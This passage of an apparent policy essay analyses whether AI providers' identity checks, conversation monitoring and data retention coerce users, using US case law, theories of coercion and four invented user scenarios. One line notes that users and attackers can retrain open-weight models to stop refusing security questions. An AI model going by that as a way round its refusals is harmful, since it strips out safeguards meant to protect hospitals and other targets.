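The coercion argument also applies to a private company, but the baseline for judging coercion is different. The state owed Speiser the same treatment as other veterans, whereas OpenAI doesn't owe a stranger an account. Someone who has already paid for a month or built a business on the API does, however, have a better claim to keep their access than a newcomer has to get it.

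Other parts of the doctrine depend on the actor being a government. Courts enforce it only against the state, and they treat burdens on speech strictly out of distrust of officials who might want to silence their critics. Much of *Perry*'s ban on certain reasons for denying a benefit also doesn't carry over to private companies, which may choose their customers partly by their views, within the limits of discrimination law. The fear that officials could get people to give up their rights one benefit at a time depends on the government controlling many benefits, while a single AI company controls one product. That fear becomes realistic for private access only if the few companies with frontier models all come to ask for the same things, or if a government gets them to do so.

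## What do users give up when they accept identification and monitoring?

The unconstitutional conditions doctrine applies only when a condition burdens some right or interest. In *Speiser* and *Perry*, that right was plainly free speech. It is less obvious what is burdened when an AI provider asks for a passport or stores a month of conversations. Loss of anonymity is probably not users' strongest objection, though they often raise it.

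### Anonymity

Los Angeles once required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people who produced and distributed it. A court fined Manuel Talley $10 for handing out unsigned leaflets that called for a boycott of shops whose suppliers would not hire minority workers. The city said the rule helped it trace fraud and libel. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck the rule down because it covered all handbills, not just fraudulent or libellous ones, and because persecuted groups had often needed anonymity to criticise their rulers.

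*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) extended this to elections. Margaret McIntyre had opposed a school tax in leaflets signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100. The Court held that an author may leave out her name for the same reason she may leave out anything else, and that this is true whether she fears retaliation or just wants privacy.

*Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) is closer to an AI provider's identity check, because the speaker had to register with an authority before speaking. The village, also in Ohio, required anyone promoting a cause door to door to get a free permit from the mayor's office and carry it. Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the rule and won, eight to one. The Court held that canvassers had an interest in keeping their names from the village even though they showed their faces to householders. It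 also doubted that the permit prevented crime, since a burglar could knock and ask for directions, which didn't require a permit.

All these people were addressing the public, but a Claude user mostly addresses a machine. An activist can pass Anthropic's identity check, draft a leaflet with Claude and hand it out unsigned. She loses her anonymity only to Anthropic and anyone who can get the records from it. If she pays by card, Anthropic probably had her name already. Her passport adds her nationality, her date of birth and a firm link between her and the account. This loss is real but smaller than Talley's, and it is greatest for people on free plans who had given only an email address.

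### What *Paxton* changed

The Supreme Court has since become more willing to let states require checks online. Texas requires age verification on commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, as Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld* explains. The Court upheld the law six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) contrasts that ruling with a 2004 case in which the Court applied a stricter test to a similar federal law and found it probably unconstitutional.

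The choice of test largely decided the case. Under strict scrutiny, a state must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. Under intermediate scrutiny, it needs only an important aim and a law that does not burden much more speech than necessary. The majority chose intermediate scrutiny because it found that the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. It reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from children includes the power to ask for proof of age. On this view, adults never had a right to see the material without proving their age. The free speech group FIRE, in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, calls the decision outcome-driven.

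This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a general-purpose model, because it justifies age checks only for material that adults may see and children may not. Most questions to a chatbot, such as those about tax, heart disease or the causes of a war, don't involve such material. After *Paxton*, a state that required age checks for a chatbot's sexual content would probably win in court, but a state that required a passport for every question would need another justification.

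Proving one's age is also different from proving one's identity. The Texas law bars the site and its verifier from keeping identifying information, whereas the checks at OpenAI and Anthropic are partly meant to link an account to a known person. *Paxton* is therefore of little use to providers in defending stored identity records.

States are already testing how far the decision goes. Another Texas law makes app stores verify users' ages and obtain parental consent before a minor downloads an app. The Supreme Court declined to block it in July 2026 (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The order did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and the litigation continues (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026). The law covers all kinds of apps, so a Texan who wants a chatbot on a new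 phone may have to prove their age to the app store before the chatbot's provider asks for anything.

### The privacy of questions

Most people use a chatbot to find something out or think something through, so their interest is closer to a reader's than a pamphleteer's. The Supreme Court protected readers in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Federal law had the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it, so people could receive the material only by telling the government they wanted it. The Court unanimously struck down the law because many people, such as schoolteachers and public officials, would be afraid to return the card.

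Neil Richards, a law professor, developed the broader argument in *Intellectual Privacy* (2015). People rarely start with a finished opinion. They read about an idea, try out a bad version of it, and perhaps discuss it with someone they trust. If they think somebody is watching, they tend to avoid anything that looks strange or disloyal, so some ideas never develop far enough to be published. Richards concluded that free speech depends on protecting thought, reading and confidential conversation. A chatbot user may be thinking, reading and talking in confidence in a single session.

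The argument applies more strongly to chatbots than to search engines because people tell chatbots more. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) point out that a search is a few words, while a prompt can be a paragraph that discloses a person's motive and state of mind. The argument also applies, at least in part, to automated monitoring, because a user who knows that software may pass a conversation to a human reviewer has a reason to be careful even if no person ever reads it.

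But Richards was mostly arguing about what the law should protect, and courts have adopted only parts of his view. Some prompts are also much closer to action than to reading, such as a request for a working program to break into a hospital's network. The case for confidentiality is strong for the vast majority of conversations but weak for a few, and a provider can't always tell them apart without looking at them.

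### Records held by companies

A user's constitutional privacy also depends on who holds the record. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine, a person who gives information to a business generally cannot invoke it when the government gets the information from that business. *United States v. Miller* (1976) applied the rule to cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied it to the numbers a person dialled at home. If the rule covered chatbots, the Fourth Amendment would not stop police from collecting conversations from the provider without a warrant.

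The Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine twice. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it extended this to Google's Location History, a feature that users must switch on. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to get data on every phone near the scene. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that users had chosen to share it. The Court rejected both arguments, six to three, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. Justice Kagan's majority opinion compared the records to a "personal journal", and to emails and documents that people regard as their own even though they are stored on Google's servers.

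*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) reduces the decision to two questions: whether the data is highly sensitive, and whether the person shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. Chat logs are easily sensitive enough. The second question is harder for a chatbot than for an online calendar, because the user sends a prompt so that the company's model will process it. But wanting an answer from software is different from wanting Anthropic's staff to read the question. Courts will probably treat prompts much like email, which a federal appeals court protected in *United States v. Warshak* (2010).

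That outcome is not certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May, before *Chatrie*, that no federal court appeared to have decided whether chatbot histories are private. According to Fallon, a lawyer who has written about both rulings, Pennsylvania's highest court had recently held that people generally have no expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy objects that bank accounts and telephones were also indispensable in the 1970s, so *Chatrie* doesn't explain well why *Miller* and *Smith* were decided the other way.

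A condition of access can weaken this protection. In *Warshak*, the court suggested that a customer might lose any reasonable expectation of privacy if the email company said it intended to "audit, inspect, and monitor" messages. The majority in *Chatrie* relied partly on Google's failure to tell users how closely it would track them or that it might give the results to the government. AI providers are more open about monitoring and disclosure. This openness is fairer to users, but it gives prosecutors a better argument that users knew what they were accepting.

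A provider's privacy policy has already counted against a user's claim of legal privilege. Benjamin Heppner, facing a fraud investigation, used Claude to work out his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could read the documents. According to his opinion, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026), Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The policy counted against Heppner even though prosecutors got the documents from an FBI search of his home, not from Anthropic.

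Providers also cite such terms in their defense when users sue. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued a woman could not sue over the disclosure of information about her ChatGPT use because she had consented to the company's terms and privacy policy.

### How stored chats reach courts and police

The largest known demand for chat records came from a civil case to which the users were not parties. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, the order covered chats that users had deleted and sessions they had marked as temporary. The court later ended the duty to keep new logs, but the publishers could still seek the data already preserved. OpenAI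 also fought a demand for a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations and lost in January 2026, according to *US court fight over ChatGPT discovery shows limits of privacy defense* (Whitford, 2026).

The preservation order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. It showed everyone else that a court can override a provider's promise to delete their conversations.

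Police usually have a suspect before they seek chat records. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud, though he may still claim privilege over particular items. A New York state judge had recently quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT logs in a private lawsuit because they were legal research and work prepared for litigation, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The two rulings may not conflict, since one concerned a criminal warrant and the other a civil subpoena, but a user who asks a chatbot for legal help can't know in advance how a court will treat the conversation.

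Investigators can also start with a prompt and look for the person who wrote it. In 2025 an unidentified suspect in a child exploitation case told an undercover agent online about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors then got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the account behind that prompt. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, considers this request properly limited but warns that the technique could be abused. A warrant for everyone who had asked about abortion pills, for example, would work the same way. Identity verification makes such searches much more productive, because the account is linked to a passport instead of a disposable email address.

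So far, few court cases are known to have used chatbot records. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 in two years. Google's experience suggests that the number could rise quickly. The company received its first warrant for data on all phones in an area in 2016, 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the opinion in *Chatrie*. The pressure became so great that Google stopped storing the location histories itself, according to Stanford CIS (2025), the university's internet law centre. The data now stays on users' phones, so Google has none to hand over.

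Providers also report users without a court order, which federal law allows in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it gave no baseline. The figure is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reports too many people or too few without knowing how many referrals concerned a real danger.

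The case for reporting a user to the police is strong when a provider has seen a warning. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's account months before the February 2026 attack in Canada, without telling the police. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are now suing the company. On 3 December a federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT logs with narrow redactions (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). A provider that monitors conversations will face blame for whatever it notices and doesn't report, so it has a growing incentive to report doubtful cases too.

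### Do people hold back?

EFF, a digital rights group, argues that without privacy protections people would avoid using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. The best evidence for this kind of chilling effect comes from researchers who compared what people looked up online before and after Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, over 32 months. Views had been rising, but after the Snowden revelations they dropped by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the measure, and then continued to decline. Comparison groups of articles did not show the same shift from growth to decline. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* used Google data on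 282 search terms in 11 countries. Traffic fell by about 2.2 percentage points for terms that people had rated as likely to get someone into trouble with the US government.

These results differ greatly, and the second is probably the better guide to ordinary behaviour, since Penney chose articles on which an effect was most likely. Neither study followed individuals, so some of the change could reflect the news of the time. Both measured responses to a sudden revelation about government spying, whereas a company's monitoring notice is milder and most people never read it.

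There is much less direct evidence about chatbot users, partly because only the providers can see what people ask before and after an identity prompt. Court records suggest that many users don't hold back. The defendant in the Palisades Fire case in Los Angeles, for example, allegedly asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. It seems more likely that such users don't know anyone can read their questions than that they don't care. If so, the chilling effect of monitoring could grow as cases like this become better known.

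### People who cannot pass the check

Some people lose access altogether because they have no acceptable document. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people worldwide had no official proof of identity, many of them children. In the United States, a University of Maryland survey published in 2024 found that nearly 21 million voting-age citizens had no current driving licence, and about 2.6 million had no government photo ID.

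Providers' rules exclude more people than these figures suggest. Anthropic rejects mobile driving licences, temporary paper IDs and scans, and asks users to have a phone with a camera. Someone waiting for a renewed licence to arrive can therefore fail the check, as can a refugee whose only papers are temporary.

Others have the right document and still fail because the software makes a mistake. Face matching can reject the real person, or it can wrongly match two different people, which mainly helps impostors. The US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that many made the second error far more often with African American or Asian faces than with white faces, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often.

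*A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies* (Kaniz Fatima, Michael Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. Like the AI providers' checks, these products compare a selfie with an identity document. One of the better products still rejected about 10% of genuine users, at similar rates across demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. The study did not link its results to named companies, so it provides no evidence about Persona specifically. But the error rates it found make OpenAI's refusal to override failed organisation checks by hand harder to defend.

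### Leaks of identity documents

Breaches have already exposed identity documents that companies collected to verify users. Discord, the chat service, confirmed in October 2025 that attackers may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs through an outside customer service contractor. Users had submitted the IDs to appeal decisions about their age. This is relevant to AI because Anthropic also gives appeals as the reason for letting its own staff view ID records. In July 2025 Tea, a dating safety app for women, confirmed a breach that exposed about 13,000 selfies and photo IDs from its account verification. Tea had told users it would delete the images.

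The claims about Persona are less well established. In February 2026, security researchers reported finding some of Persona's interface code on an exposed server. They inferred from the code that the company compares faces with watchlists and can send reports to government agencies. Persona disputed their account and said the files were not sensitive. The report is a reason to ask Persona for clearer answers, but it isn't evidence of a loss like those at Discord and Tea, because the researchers did not show that anyone's passport or selfie had leaked.

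A single firm that holds identity documents for several AI companies is an attractive target for hackers. If face data is stolen, users can't replace it as they would a password. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about this concentration of identity data, and that Anthropic's help page gives no specific period after which Persona deletes it.

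### Can identification protect the user?

Providers can reply that anonymous accounts carry risks for users too. In 2023 the security company Group-IB found saved ChatGPT logins from more than 100,000 infected devices for sale on criminal markets. A buyer can read the owner's old conversations, which may reveal far more than a passport number, and can misuse the account and get the owner banned. A provider that knows the owner's identity can return the account to the right person and require new proof of identity when someone logs in from an unfamiliar place.

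This is a good argument for strong login security, but only a partial one for identity checks. A provider can keep a thief out by confirming that today's user is the same person as yesterday's, and a hardware key can do that without a name. A passport helps mainly when the owner has also lost the key. Verification also gives criminals a reason to hijack verified accounts, as Avivah Litan warned.

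## Is it coercive to make access depend on these conditions?

Providers can answer most accusations of coercion by pointing out that nobody has to use Claude or ChatGPT. A person who dislikes a passport check can decline to use the service, and a company that doesn't want Anthropic to store its prompts can buy another product. For many users, this answer is probably good enough.

As a general rule, though, it would also clear a robber who demands your money or your life, since he leaves you a choice too. The opposite rule, that a demand is coercive whenever someone badly wants the thing on offer, also fails. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, the philosopher Scott Anderson imagines owning a first edition of *On Liberty* that a collector feels his life is incomplete without. Anderson can ask a high price for the book, and few people would call that coercion.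 Unlike the robber's victim, the collector is no worse off than before if he refuses.

### Threats, offers and the slave owner's bargain

Philosophers distinguish threats from offers. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves a person worse off than some baseline, and an offer if accepting it leaves them better off than that baseline. Most philosophers have held that threats can coerce and offers can't, so whether conditions on access can be coercive depends largely on the choice of baseline.

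Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion" is the usual starting point. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, Nozick distinguished what a person can normally expect from what morality requires. The two usually agree; people normally expect not to be shot, and are entitled not to be. They differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick thought the right baseline was whichever course of events the recipient would prefer, so the slave faces a threat.

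Harry Frankfurt objected that normal expectations are an unstable guide. The ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than they were last week, but the merchant has only made them a worse offer. A provider could say the same about identity verification, since it now offers a frontier model on worse terms by also requiring personal data. That is a fair reply to someone opening a first account. It is less convincing when the customer has already paid, because Frankfurt's merchant changes only the terms of future sales. The subscriber in New Zealand lost the account two days after paying.

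Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relied mainly on the moral baseline, under which the proposal must be wrongful, but also required that the person be justified in giving in to it. A threat to trample someone's flowers is wrongful, but it doesn't justify killing a stranger to save the flowers. Most AI users easily meet this second requirement, because handing over their own passports harms nobody else. It matters more for a lawyer or therapist who accepts data retention, since the stored conversations may contain a client's secrets.

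### Which baseline should a court use?

In a 1984 article, the law professor Seth Kreimer proposed three baselines for judging conditions on government benefits. Baker's *The Prices of Rights* lists them as history, equality and prediction. The history baseline is the earlier position of the person who refuses the condition. The equality baseline is the position of similar people who don't exercise the right in question. The prediction baseline is what the government would have done if it had been unable to impose the condition.

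The condition in *Speiser* was a threat because it left Speiser worse off on all three comparisons. Veterans had received the tax exemption before California asked for a declaration, other veterans still received it, and the state would hardly have abolished the exemption for everyone if a court had forbidden the declaration.

The prediction baseline is the least familiar, and it may be the most useful for AI. Writing about contracts and constitutional law in 2016, Einer Elhauge proposed a similar test, under which a threat coerces only if the person making it would not have carried out the threatened act had they been unable to make threats. A provider is giving a warning if it would rather withdraw a dangerous capability than supply it to unknown users. If it would supply the capability anyway, and threatens to withhold it only to get a passport scan, it is making a threat in Elhauge's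 sense.

Kathleen Sullivan, in *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty*, thought the search for coercion was a mistake. She argued that to tell a threat from an offer, one must first decide what the person is entitled to expect. American constitutional law entitles people to very few government benefits, so it gives judges no baseline for telling the two apart. A judge who finds coercion has therefore already assumed some entitlement, usually without defending it.

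Elston (1993), in *Artists and Unconstitutional Conditions*, shows how easily the answer changes with the way the benefit is defined. The federal government once funded public broadcasters on condition that they didn't air editorials. If the benefit is "funding for public broadcasting", a station that editorialises loses something because of its speech. If the benefit is "funding for broadcasting without editorials", the station was never eligible and loses nothing. Baker likewise argues that the state always wins if courts compare a conditional benefit with no benefit, and always loses if they compare it with the same benefit free of conditions.

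An AI provider's product can be redescribed in the same way, either as "Claude" with a passport check added or as "Claude for people who have shown a passport". But a paid subscription provides a clearer baseline than a public benefit. Sullivan's complaint was partly that constitutional law recognised no right to rely on a benefit continuing, whereas a subscription is a contract, so the customer has something definite to expect until the end of the period. That baseline is still weaker than it sounds, because providers usually reserve the right to change their terms.

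### Who bears the condition?

Sullivan also objected that coercion is too narrow a test. If a governing party offers tax breaks to opponents who change sides, it weakens the opposition whether the opponents feel forced or merely tempted. She therefore proposed looking at how a condition distributes rights. A condition can shift power from citizens to the state, favour some people's way of using a right over others', or create a lower class of people who have fewer rights because they depend on the government. Her example of the last was a rule that made welfare for mothers depend on sterilisation after a third child, under which poorer women would have to give up a freedom that richer women kept.

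Baker's study of the Supreme Court's decisions on public assistance supports this last concern. In the 23 cases she examined, the Court talked about choice and coercion consistently, but its results showed no obvious matching pattern. Almost all the results fit a simpler rule that the Court had never stated, which was that it would defer to the legislature unless a condition made people who could not earn a living give up more to exercise their rights than people who could.

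A version of that rule fits AI access rather well. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some commercial customers can temporarily get zero data retention even on the newest models, and the company is introducing a system that lets organisations keep the monitoring data on cloud servers they control. The page describes no similar option for individual subscribers. A bank asking about its own legal exposure may therefore get more privacy than a tenant asking the same model about an eviction, which is a problem even if neither is coerced.

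### Can the test do without baselines?

In *Coercion, Compulsion, and the ACA*, Mitchell Berman (2012) tries to defend the concept of coercion by separating it from compulsion. He describes a law graduate with large debts whose only job offer comes from a firm whose clients she finds objectionable. Having no real choice, she is compelled by circumstances to take the job, but nobody has coerced her. Berman contrasts her with a man who hands over a briefcase containing the family savings to a thug threatening moderate violence. The thug coerces the man, even though the man could and should have resisted or run.

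Berman argued that coercion, meaning wrongful pressure, should matter in law, and that the amount of pressure doesn't determine whether it is wrongful. In his view, a threat to withhold a benefit is wrongful if the reason for withholding it would be bad, and the clearest bad reason is to punish people for using a right or to discourage others from using it.

Berman's 2001 article was called "Coercion Without Baselines", but his test still seems to need a baseline. It says the government must not treat a person "less well than it otherwise would" in order to punish them, and finding out what the government otherwise would have done is close to Kreimer's prediction test. Berman's test is an improvement because a court must also look at the government's reasons. For AI, the answer depends on why a provider would turn away someone who won't identify themselves. Refusing access is not coercive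 if unidentified users are too dangerous with a particular capability, however badly the person needs it, but it is coercive if the provider wants face scans for some unrelated purpose. Outsiders can rarely see a company's reasons beyond the ones it publishes, which makes the test hard to apply.

According to a law journal's review of Richard Epstein's 1993 book *Bargaining with the State*, he would have courts begin by asking whether the state has used monopoly power. *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926) illustrates the problem. The Frosts carried citrus fruit under a single private contract, and California would let them use the public highways only if they accepted regulation as a carrier open to everyone. There was no rival network of roads, so the state could demand something unrelated to road use. The Supreme Court struck the condition down.

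No AI company has that sort of control. Each is the only source of its own newest model, but that advantage may last only until a competitor catches up. Epstein's approach also helps the providers' case because, as his critic Abrams notes, he was concerned about exchanges that affect outsiders too. If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital took no part in the deal between the attacker and the provider, so "both sides agreed" isn't a full defence of selling access without conditions either.

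### Highway money and Medicaid

In judging whether a condition is coercive, the Supreme Court has looked mostly at how much is lost by refusing it. In *South Dakota v. Dole*, a state that kept a drinking age below 21 stood to lose 5% of certain federal highway grants. That was less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget, and the Court regarded it as mild encouragement.

*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012) concerned Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states fund jointly. The Affordable Care Act required states to cover many more adults, and a state that refused risked losing all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for patients it already covered. Medicaid made up over 20% of the average state's spending, and federal funds covered 50% to 83% of the cost, so a state could lose more than a tenth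 of its budget. Chief Justice Roberts called this "a gun to the head", and seven of the nine justices found it coercive. They didn't say where encouragement ends and coercion begins, and Elhauge reports that critics have called the standard amorphous and meaningless.

Berman had argued three months earlier that the Medicaid threat was unconstitutional, but he thought the size of the sum was irrelevant. In his view, the federal government was willing to help pay for disabled patients, so it had no good reason to stop when a state declined to cover a different group, except to punish the refusal. The Court's remedy also fits this reasoning, because it let states turn down the expansion, forgo the new money and keep the old.

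This gives a practical test for AI access that doesn't depend on a percentage. The test is whether a provider attaches a new condition only to a new capability or uses the whole account as leverage. OpenAI's organisation verification does the former, since anyone it doesn't approve keeps their existing access. Anthropic has not said that its users would keep theirs. If it closed an ordinary account because the user wouldn't show a passport to open one extra feature, that would look much like the Medicaid threat. Closing the account over evidence of misuse on it would not, because the misuse is a reason to withdraw the whole account.

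### Home visits and drug tests

The cases closest to monitoring come from welfare. Barbara James received public aid for her young son, who lived with her in the Bronx. In 1969 a caseworker gave notice of a home visit. James offered to answer questions somewhere else but refused to let the caseworker in, and the city moved to end her payments. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three.

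Justice Blackmun reasoned that the visit wasn't a search in the constitutional sense, because nobody would enter without the mother's permission, and if she refused, the aid would simply stop. Even if it were a search, he wrote, it was reasonable, since visits came with notice, involved no force and served the child's welfare. He also compared the state to a private donor, who naturally wants to know what happens to the money. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the government was trying to "buy up" constitutional rights. He asked whether the Court would have taken the same view of a wealthy farmer on crop subsidies.

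Florida went further in 2011 by requiring every applicant for cash assistance to pass a drug test. Luis Lebron, a Navy veteran and student raising a small son, met the other requirements but refused the test. In *Lebron v. Secretary of the Florida Department of Children and Families* (2014), a federal appeals court struck the law down. The state argued that applicants consented to the test, but the court said that submitting to a test to qualify for a benefit isn't the kind of consent that makes a search reasonable. Florida also lacked evidence that drug problems were unusually common among applicants. Of the 4,046 people tested while the law was in force, 108 failed, or about 2.7%.

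The appeals court could not overrule *Wyman*, so it distinguished the case on the ground that a home visit by consent was not a search, while a compulsory urine test clearly was. That distinction is a bit thin, since most people would probably rather give a urine sample than have an official look around their bedroom. The evidence better explains the difference. A caseworker looks at how the child is living, which is what the aid is for, while Florida tested for drug use, which turned out to be rare among applicants.

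Automated monitoring resembles *Wyman* in that a classifier that reads prompts examines how people use what the provider supplies, much as Blackmun's donor tracks how the money is spent. But the classifier reads every message, whereas James's caseworker came by appointment and then left. Checks on a user's background or device look more like Florida's tests, because they gather facts about the person other than how they use the model.

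*Lebron* may also protect the individual more than American law usually does. Slobogin and Weisburd (2024) observe that courts often treat a decision as voluntary even when the government used heavy psychological pressure to get it. Levine, Nash and Schapiro (2024), in *The Unconstitutional Conditions Vacuum in Criminal Procedure*, point out that the Supreme Court has not applied the unconstitutional conditions doctrine to criminal procedure, where defendants routinely give up rights in return for leniency. A judge used to those cases would probably see little coercion in requiring users to accept conditions before they can use a model.

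### What can a user turn to instead?

Whichever theory one prefers, it matters what happens to people who refuse. Their most obvious alternative is a rival provider, and providers' terms differ. OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which are not on Anthropic's list, so a person who fails one company's check may pass the other's.

Buying the same model from another seller helps less, because Anthropic applies its 30-day retention rule to its "Covered Models" wherever they are sold, including on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It has designated six such models since June 2026, three of which are available only to approved partners.

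Customers with ZDR can keep it on earlier Claude models, so an older model is a real alternative. But Anthropic designates a model as Covered when its capabilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and carry elevated risk, so by its own account the condition applies to models that the older ones don't match. Providers also eventually retire old models, so customers will have fewer alternatives unless newer models without the condition replace them.

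Only open-weight models can let users avoid a provider's conditions entirely. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one without an account and without anyone else seeing the prompts. The best of them lag behind the frontier, by about three months on average according to an October 2025 estimate from the research group Epoch AI. That estimate was based on general benchmark performance, and the gap may be larger in particular kinds of work. The biggest open models need expensive machines, so most people use them through a hosting company, which has its own terms and may keep logs.

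It is harder to measure how much people depend on frontier models. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% said they used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professionals used them every day. This shows that going without AI would now be a handicap for a programmer, but not that using a model a few months old would be. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 isn't good evidence either. At least one business customer went to court over it, but Anthropic had released the model only three days before, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it.

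Most individuals can switch providers easily. They need another subscription and perhaps an afternoon to move their files and get used to the new model. A company that has built a model into its product has to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and often put the new supplier through a security review. Switching gets harder the longer a customer has been with one provider, which is a reason to judge a condition more strictly when it is imposed on existing customers long after they signed up.

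### Four users

Four invented cases illustrate the differences. A hobbyist researching her family history is asked to verify her identity when she tries a new feature, and she will keep the rest of her account if she declines. A freelance programmer must verify his identity or lose a paid account that he uses every day for clients who expect frontier tools. A security researcher completes OpenAI's vetting for cybersecurity work and is turned down. A refugee tries to open a first account with a provider that requires identification from everyone, but has no document it accepts.

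| User | Worse off than before? (history) | Worse off than similar people? (equality) | Worse off than if the provider could not impose the condition? (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | No | No, if everyone who opens the feature gets the prompt | Probably, if the feature is harmless |
| Freelance programmer | Yes | Not compared with other subscribers; perhaps compared with staff on a company plan | Probably |
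| Security researcher | No | Yes, compared with researchers at approved businesses | No |
| Refugee | No | Yes, compared with anyone who has a passport | Yes, for ordinary access |

The hobbyist's case shows that a threat can be minor. A provider that could not ask for identification would probably open a harmless feature to everybody, so on the prediction baseline the check makes her worse off and counts as a threat. But she loses only the feature and can refuse without much trouble, so it would be silly to give her case the same name as the Medicaid threat and expect the same response.

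The programmer has the best claim of coercion, because he loses access that the provider used to give him without a check. The provider might respond with Nozick's view, described in Zimmerman's *Coercive wage offers* (1981), that an employer who offers a poor worker a bad job doesn't coerce him, because the employer is acting within his rights. Zimmerman disagreed with making coercion depend on rights in this way, and argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it also stops the other from getting something better. On either view, the programmer's claim is fairly weak against a provider that leaves him free to go to a rival. His clients' expectations put pressure on him, but the provider didn't create most of them, so he is partly in the position of Berman's law graduate.

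Whether the check is coercive could depend on its timing. If the provider announces it in advance and applies it when his subscription renews, he can finish his current jobs and try a competitor, and the proposal is then something like Frankfurt's price rise. If the provider locks his account on a working day and asks for a passport before he can get his files back, it is using his unfinished work as leverage.

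Coercion is the wrong complaint for the researcher to make. She agreed to everything OpenAI asked. Without vetting, the company would probably not offer its most capable security models to anyone outside, so the programme gives some people access without taking any from her. By the equality baseline, the problem is that Red access is mainly for approved businesses, so an equally skilled person working alone can't get it. She also can't find out what counted against her. Her alternatives may be better than they seem, because users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing security questions, which they can't do with an older closed model. Attackers can retrain open-weight models too, so vetting can't keep such help from all of them.

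The refugee doesn't face a choice. Baker separates conditions that give people a choice of actions from conditions that disqualify them for something they cannot change, and she treats the second kind as a matter of discrimination. A missing passport isn't quite an unchangeable trait, but a person who has fled a government can't safely ask it for a new one. The history baseline doesn't capture this exclusion, since someone who never had an account has nothing to lose. OpenAI's broader list of documents might help, but the document must also come from "your country's government", and it isn't obvious which country that is for a refugee. Sullivan's concern about a lower class of rights-holders fits this case better than any theory of coercion does.

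### If every leading provider asks for the same thing

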